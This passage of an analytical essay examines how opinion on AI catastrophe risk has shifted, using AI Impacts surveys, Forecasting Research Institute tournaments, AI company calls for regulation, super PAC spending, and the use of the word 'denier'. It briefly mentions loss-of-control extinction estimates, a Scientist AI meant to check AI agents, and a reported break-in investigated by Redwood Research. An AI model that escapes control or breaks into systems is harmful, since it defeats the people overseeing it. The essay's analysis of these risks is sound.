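A change toward less worry needs the same scrutiny. The political writer Richard Hanania, introducing an email exchange with Pinker, says that his conversations with Pinker and with the economist Robin Hanson, another critic of AI doom, had "shifted my views quite a bit". He was persuaded by argument rather than new evidence about how AI systems behave. That is legitimate, but he was hearing mostly from one side, which he partly acknowledges by explaining that he already knew both men personally. He doesn't say how likely he thought a catastrophe was before or after, so there is too little evidence to call this a refinement.

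Alexander may have become less worried too, but his reported estimates, which range from 20% to 33%, are weak evidence of a trend. The one-in-three estimate that Pinker cites comes from a March 2023 essay. If the one-in-five estimate is more recent, his odds have fallen from 1:2 to 1:4. Evidence only twice as likely if AI is safe as if it is not would justify that change. However, Robbins gives Alexander's figure as 25 to 30%.

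Bengio is a better-documented case. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic over the past year because of research at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. LawZero is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own and could act as a check on AI agents that do. This is a specific reason, and it concerns safety rather than capability, as evidence for a lower estimate of danger must. But the design, though promising, is not yet a working system. Even if it works, it will protect people only if the companies building the most powerful agents decide to use it.

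## How expert and forecaster opinion moved as a whole

In polls of AI researchers, the median respondent has never called human-level AI impossible. After 2022, researchers expected it much sooner, but their median estimate of the danger was the same in 2023 as in 2016. The polls therefore do not show the field moving from "impossible" to "not soon" to "not dangerous".

### Surveys of AI researchers

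By 2012 and 2013, most experts surveyed thought human-level AI was possible. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that the median respondent gave it even odds of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has the longest series of polls. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without disruption. This is a stricter standard than AGI. Its first three surveys gave these results:

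| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome, if human-level AI exists (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similar (median) | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Loss of control over AI causes extinction or similar (median) | not asked | 10% | 10% |

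The expected date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median risk estimates did not change.

The share of worried researchers did not clearly rise either. In 2022, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, puts the share between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The 51% must come from the question about losing control, because the median answer to the other questions was 5%, so at most half of respondents can have answered 10% or higher. On the question that AI Impacts had asked since 2016, the share therefore rose by at most two points and may have fallen.

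AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but he does not say which version of the question they answered. The median at least doubled in a year if they answered the general version, but changed little if they answered the version about losing control.

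The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and to 72% in 2024. Most of the increase came while expected AI timelines were steady, so it was not a reaction to shorter timelines.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent poll in which more than half of the researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This poll doesn't extend the series because it concerns policy.

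### What the 5% measures

When a risk estimate stays the same, it can look as if people lowered one probability enough to offset a rise in another. Whether they did depends on how the question was worded.

In the oldest question, respondents assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the median answers in 2016 as 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These answers measure only the chance of disaster *given* human-level AI. Expecting AI sooner doesn't by itself require someone to change that figure, though it should raise their estimate of the risk by a particular year.

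The newer questions do not assume that human-level AI will exist, so an offsetting revision could in principle show up in them. In one, respondents give the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. A researcher who was already nearly certain that AI would arrive eventually has little reason to change this answer when the expected date moves from 2060 to 2047. In 2023, AI Impacts added a version with a 100-year deadline, which also had a median of 5%, but a century is too long for the answers to reveal much. If a researcher raises the chance of human-level AI within that time from 80% to 90%, and thinks it has a 6% chance of causing disaster, the overall risk goes from 4.8% to 5.4%, and most people would write 5% both times.

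To detect offsetting, a pollster would have to ask the same people repeatedly about a nearer year, such as 2040.

The medians are also crude. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts gave each version of the question to different people at random, and suggests that the median may lie close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If so, a very small shift in opinion could double a median of 5%, though opinion could also shift a good deal without moving it.

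Wording affects the dates even more. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Instead, the gap is 69 years, more than five times as large as the move from 2060 to 2047. The 2047 date is therefore not a precise forecast, but the move is still meaningful because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated almost all of the earlier questions word for word.

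### Who answered

Each survey reached different people, so some of the change may reflect who responded. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the expected date moved so much, was also the first in the series to invite authors from six publication venues instead of two. ChatGPT is more likely to be the main cause, since it surprised many researchers, but the published medians alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

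*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) tracked changes in individuals' views by including some of the 2016 respondents in a survey in late 2019. New respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060, much as the 2016 group had. The people who answered both surveys moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant. The survey came before the large shift of 2022 to 2023, so it can't show whether individuals made that shift.

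Critics worry more about the people who didn't answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 AI Impacts survey may have had an alarmist bias. About 85% of the people contacted did not take part, and if most of them think the danger is negligible, the true median is well below 5%.

Grace answers this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. More importantly, the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, though it doesn't show what people who ignored the invitation think.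 A bias that stays constant between surveys would also distort the level of concern more than the trend.

A debate at Harvard shows how strong self-selection can be. The audience answered a slightly altered version of the general extinction question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% before the event, ten times the figure for AI researchers.

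### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the period up to 2100:

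| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The superforecasters were less worried about AI than about nuclear weapons, which they gave a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore reflect who agreed to take part.

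By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
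| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Williams cites the superforecasters' 2.3% as evidence that people who expect superintelligence soon have forecast capabilities better than their critics. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but they also thought the gold medal was unlikely, giving it an 8.6% chance.

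On climate technology, the forecasts of faster progress were less accurate. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were further off. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that continued the existing trend.

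The institute also found that the people who made the best short-term forecasts did not agree about long-term risks. The correlation between accuracy and estimates of each risk was close to zero. So although the superforecasters predicted AI benchmarks poorly and the experts did better, this is not enough to show that the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk is more accurate. However, the accuracy scores covered subjects from bioweapons to hydrogen, so they are little help in judging whether the people who foresaw AI progress were more worried about it.

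### Superforecasters after their misses

Superforecasters might have been expected to raise their estimates of the danger after learning that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, but the institute's next study came too early to test this. In 2023, two years before the Olympiad result, it had 22 people who disagreed about AI discuss the subject for weeks. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried experts put it at 20%. The two sides were still far apart after the discussion.

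A later panel offers better evidence on capability because the same people were surveyed twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. They estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. A change in who took part cannot explain these increases. However, about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

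On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. They expect AGI in 2047, if it comes before 2100, and the experts expect it in 2050. They also predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Both groups may have been too cautious again. They expected that at the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with that reliability would take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

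There is less evidence about whether experts and superforecasters have become more worried. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The written summary gives these figures only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have moved from their 2022 figure of 2.13%. Both expert figures are below the 12% that experts gave in 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the 2022 group included so many people from effective altruism.

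The superforecasters do expect AI to cause serious harm. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. But about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

Even a superforecaster who updated correctly might have raised their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 only slightly. If someone in 2022 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the risk of extinction at 0.38%, and they now give AGI an 80% chance but still consider it equally dangerous, their risk estimate rises to about 0.6%. The increase should be larger for anyone who thinks speed itself is dangerous, as the experts' figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress imply. If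 progress must be either slow or rapid, and someone with those figures raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their overall estimate should rise from 3.6% to 5.2%.

Superforecasters as a group have given up much of their skepticism that AGI will arrive soon. In a 2022 tournament, they gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. They already thought AI was not dangerous at the time of that tournament, so they did not adopt that view after their forecasts failed. They have lost one of two reasons for being unworried, but nobody has yet published a before-and-after measurement of how much that changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

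## Motives, money and the word "denier"

People who compare AI skeptics with climate skeptics often accuse the AI skeptics of changing their arguments and also suggest that somebody is paying for their doubt, as fossil fuel companies paid for some of the doubt about climate change. In 2026, however, the heads of the leading AI companies are among the loudest people warning about AI, and many skeptics suspect that the warnings serve the industry.

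### Doubt as a product

Tobacco companies worked out the method in the 1950s, when research began to link smoking with lung cancer. Governments are slow to restrict a profitable product while its harm seems uncertain, so the companies only had to persuade politicians and the public that scientists were still arguing, not prove that cigarettes were safe. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969.

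Other industries later used the same method against research on acid rain, toxic chemicals and global warming. Exxon is the best-known climate case. Its scientists began modeling global warming in the late 1970s, and a 2023 study in *Science*, which Rahmstorf co-wrote, found that most of their projections had been accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was. But industry money explains only part of climate skepticism. People who opposed regulation on principle also joined in, and some of them would have said the same things without being paid.

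Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2018 that companies could use skepticism about superintelligence in this way. He called skepticism politicized when people voice it for a purpose other than understanding the subject, and he accepted that one statement can serve both purposes. He did not take a side on whether the skeptics were right.

Baum expected the tactic to work even better for AI than it had for tobacco. The people who understand AI best are the ones building it, as if tobacco growers had been the ones studying whether smoking causes cancer. Many AI researchers were already skeptical, partly because earlier promises about AI had ended in funding cuts, so a company could easily find sincere skeptics to quote. Experiments are unlikely to settle the question, because a test that confirmed the danger might itself cause a catastrophe. Some of the companies that might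 build superintelligence also run the platforms where people get their news.

In 2018 Baum found hardly any of this. Skeptics were not running ad campaigns, and few attacked the scholars they disagreed with. He thought Pinker resembled some well-known political skeptics in being a senior scholar speaking outside his own field, but he knew of no evidence about Pinker's motives. The resemblance proves little, since the same description fits Stephen Hawking, a physicist who warned about AI.

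Baum also considered whether companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation. That doesn't quite fit the events of 2026 either, because the companies are asking for regulation.

### Companies that ask for limits

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On November 30, Amodei proposed a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main parts: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called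 for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

Skeptics have offered several explanations for why AI companies would ask Congress for the power to stop them from making their own product, a request that is hard to imagine from a cigarette maker of the 1950s. Alexander sorts these explanations into three groups. The companies' warnings may be hype, because an AI that could kill everyone also sounds capable of handling a company's paperwork. They may be meant to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or they may be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

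The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that it now seems to believe the myth itself. He wants critics to challenge this framing rather than the probabilities. He is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an authority on its effects on society. But his own examples of earlier warnings include Hawking, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute. None of them ran an AI company, so the industry can't have started the story, though it has spread it.

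David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes the regulatory capture argument. He says Amodei's rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies making small custom models could not. For example, a $20 million audit would cost less than 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, which was $45 billion, but twice the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million.

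This is a good objection to a badly designed law, whatever Amodei's motives are. Congress could address it by exempting small models, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. The objection is weaker against the 60-to-90-day wait, which would mostly burden companies that use their newest model to build the next one.

Trump, by contrast, asked in September why AI companies wanted rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports. He and Sacks can't both be right about the same rules, because rules that large AI companies can easily afford won't bankrupt them.

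Someone can also suspect the companies and still want regulation. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Tobacco regulation provides a precedent. In 2009 Philip Morris supported a law that put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration, and its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would protect the leading brand. They may have been right about the company's motive, but that does not change the fact that cigarettes cause cancer.

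### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks all three stories are clearly false. He first points out that experts with no stake in the companies are worried too, including many academics and people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. Alexander adds that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

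These cases are strong evidence that many people who warn are sincere. They don't quite establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because the survey he cites does not compare the two groups. Some outsiders also have financial ties to the companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder whose future money depends in large part on two stock market listings, supports Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in. That is a conflict of interest, but it gives a safety group a reason to go easy on AI companies and avoid frightening their investors.

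Alexander's second point is that company leaders were worried about AI before their companies existed. In October 2013, Amodei and Yudkowsky discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he can't have invented the fear to sell Claude.

Amodei still sees the same danger but has changed his remedy, so the questions that distinguish a retreat from a refinement apply to him too. In a 2017 podcast interview, he worried that competing companies would neglect safety and hoped to get them to cooperate. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which joined the competition. In November 2026 he wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

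He had a reason to give up on voluntary cooperation. The companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29 to police themselves, but two months later VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement. Giving up on cooperation refined his position, but the decision to compete is harder to defend. Anthropic usually argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be at the front. Nearly every competitor could say the same, just as nearly every country can say that its emissions make no difference. To make the argument testable, Amodei would have to state when Anthropic would stop even if no law required it. He has disclosed that it delayed training its next model by six weeks, which is at least a small sacrifice.

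Alexander's last point is that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and events offer some support. The alarm in September sent stocks falling, and by October lawmakers saw AI leaders as "a monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). A plot could still have existed and failed, but the executives repeated their warnings in November, after they had seen the reaction.

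Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the executives made the danger up, but not Ball's claim that they have come to believe a story that flatters them. Sincere people can profit from what they believe, and Amodei may find it easier to believe in strict safety rules if his company expects to meet them.

### Who pays whom

Two political networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections, and the industry supplied much of the money for both. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced the funding through election filings. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates.

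| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Opposes rules that "constrain" AI innovation | Wants safety rules |
| Known funding | $125 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Given to a super PAC aimed at Democrats | $20 million | $15.4 million |
| Given to a super PAC aimed at Republicans | $20 million | $7.9 million |

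Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC in the Public First network. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its own gift could not go toward elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a group can spend the restricted gift on salaries and research and use other donors' money for ads. Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

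The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed also lost in November.

This is the kind of large spending that Baum did not find in 2018, but it differs from the tobacco strategy because the ads Koltai describes do not mention AI. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas for belonging to it, and the other side's ads also changed with the audience. The money bought influence over who would write the rules, but little public doubt about whether AI is dangerous.

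Oddly, Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence after helping to fund a group that opposes regulation. He may have changed his mind, or he may want international limits while opposing other rules. His next donations will be better evidence of his views than another memo. Some observers would trust neither camp. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds together the money from OpenAI's and Anthropic's people, over $180 million in total, and compares the industry with oil and drug companies that spent heavily to shape their own regulation.

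The clearest sign of organized doubt is on social media. Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) sorts more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon announced his resignation on September 8. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or people close to them. But some had no known link to the industry, and an unplanned reaction to a thread with 173 million views would also produce a spike. Johnston did not analyze the people spreading the warnings in the same way, though he grants that well-funded groups promote those warnings too.

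In the Stanford Review, Justin Wang (2026, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*) makes the opposite accusation, alleging a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown through a network of charities, nonprofits and political committees. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*) likewise thinks Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated media strategy, but adds that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Coxon could be sincere and still be part of a media strategy. Climate scientists and campaigners also plan their publicity, and that does not make them wrong.

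### The comparison turned around

Some writers reverse the comparison, likening people who warn about AI to climate alarmists whose predictions failed. Trump called fear of an AI takeover "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". On the climate-skeptic site Watts Up With That?, Eric Worrall sums up his objection in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (2026): "Hacking a weak computer system does not equal global doomsday." Two days later the site ran *Pumpkin Spice and the AI Apocalypse* (2026), which mocks warnings from Anthropic's researchers as an autumn ritual. In October it published *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (2026), which blames a charity movement for much of the fear. The article's summary describes funding a push for global governance of AI as "crazy".

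Worrall's point is limited but correct. A break-in is not an apocalypse, and anyone who cites a break-in as evidence of an apocalypse has to explain the connection. The joke about ritual is weaker, because a warning repeated every year can still be true.

The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* makes the fullest case. It describes a "climate template" in which activists predict catastrophe by a certain date, demand sweeping government powers, and pick a new date when that one passes. It also names people who have warned about both dangers, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

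Some climate predictions failed in this way. In 2012 the sea-ice researcher Peter Wadhams expected Arctic summer ice to disappear by 2015 or 2016. In 2016 the ecologist Guy McPherson said he couldn't imagine a human on the planet in ten years, a forecast that Issues & Insights' *Humanity Has Only A Few More Months To Live* (2026) recalled in May. But the site calls McPherson a "crank", and the central forecast of climate science, that the world would keep warming, has come true. Mainstream scientists have also argued against extreme predictions. PJ Media's *The consequences of talking about climate doom for 30 years* (2023) quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather as saying that many of his colleagues had recently spent more time arguing with "the doomers" than with the deniers.

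The Dossier's evidence about AI mostly concerns jobs. It cites researchers at Yale and Anthropic who found no general rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI. That counts against claims that mass layoffs had already begun, but it has no bearing on extinction. The article also calls the central claim "testable right now" but later calls the prophecy unfalsifiable. When it concedes that hiring of junior programmers has softened, it blames employers for believing the alarm. That may be partly true, but it lets the article count both steady and falling employment in its favor, which is the fault it finds in its opponents.

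The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* describes Geoffrey Hinton and others as filling the gap left by climate campaigners who have moved on. New people replacing old ones would change who is in the group without anyone changing their views, which is no better evidence of bad faith here than in Bregman's list of AI skeptics. McKibben is a better example, but he has added a worry about AI without giving up his worry about climate change.

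### What a motive can show

A motive can't make a claim false, because the facts about AI do not depend on who benefits from them. It can still make a person's word worth less. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that a product is dangerous. A company with nothing to gain from warning people might do so 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not. Its warning should raise the reader's estimate to

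(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A company that profits from warnings about AI might be 80% likely to issue one whether or not the danger is real. Its warning is then not evidence of danger or safety, and a reader who put the risk at 10% has no reason to change that estimate. Someone who becomes less worried about AI because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is worried has therefore made a mistake. The same discount applies to reassurance from investors whose profits depend on avoiding regulation.

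Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. The Berkeley Earth project took $150,000 from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, who opposed climate regulation, and then confirmed the warming. The source of the money made the result more convincing to people who distrusted climate scientists. Coxon's resignation deserves some extra weight for the same reason, though giving up money is better evidence that he believes the warning than that it is correct. Readers who can examine the argument or the data themselves have much less need to guess at motives.

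### What the label does

Calling someone a denier is a claim about motive as well as evidence, because it suggests that the person refuses to accept what they could easily see. The word fits best where documents show a company contradicting its own scientists. Experts disagree about AI risk, so the word fits poorly there, although Bregman and Yampolskiy both use it.

The label is also easy to use without naming anyone. In *The rise of AI denialism*, the technology executive Louis Rosenberg attributes several opinions to pundits and explains them as the first stage of grief at losing humanity's intellectual supremacy. Richard Stevens, a lawyer at the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, objects in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* that Rosenberg does not name a single denialist. Stevens calls this explanation "poisoning the well", since it discredits critics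 before anyone has heard them. He would accept the label for someone who said that AI systems never improve.

His complaint is fair, whatever one thinks of his institute. Without a name and a quotation, nobody can check what a person said, whether they later changed their mind, or whether they ever held the view. A diagnosis of grief is also nearly impossible to refute, because any objection the critic raises is treated as a symptom. AI risk skeptics do the same thing when they call someone a "doomer" instead of answering their argument about AI.

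The climate case gives some reason to expect such labels to backfire, but no direct proof. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post by someone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously, cites political scientist Deborah Guber's 2013 study of how opinion on global warming split along party lines. About half of the American public became more skeptical as the evidence grew stronger and experts converged. The post attributes this to people's tendency to believe what their friends believe, and warns that people stop listening when they sense disrespect. However, Guber's study did not test the word "denier", and politicians were dividing over climate in the same years, so the label may have contributed little.

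The label also fits many skeptics poorly. The British skeptics in the 2010 survey were less certain of their views and more ambivalent than other people, so many of them might have listened to an argument. The post's one hopeful example from AI is Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, who had been highly skeptical of the danger but seemed largely persuaded when the writer Erik Hoel explained it to him gently. He is only one person, and the alarming behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that year may have influenced him as much as Hoel's manner did.
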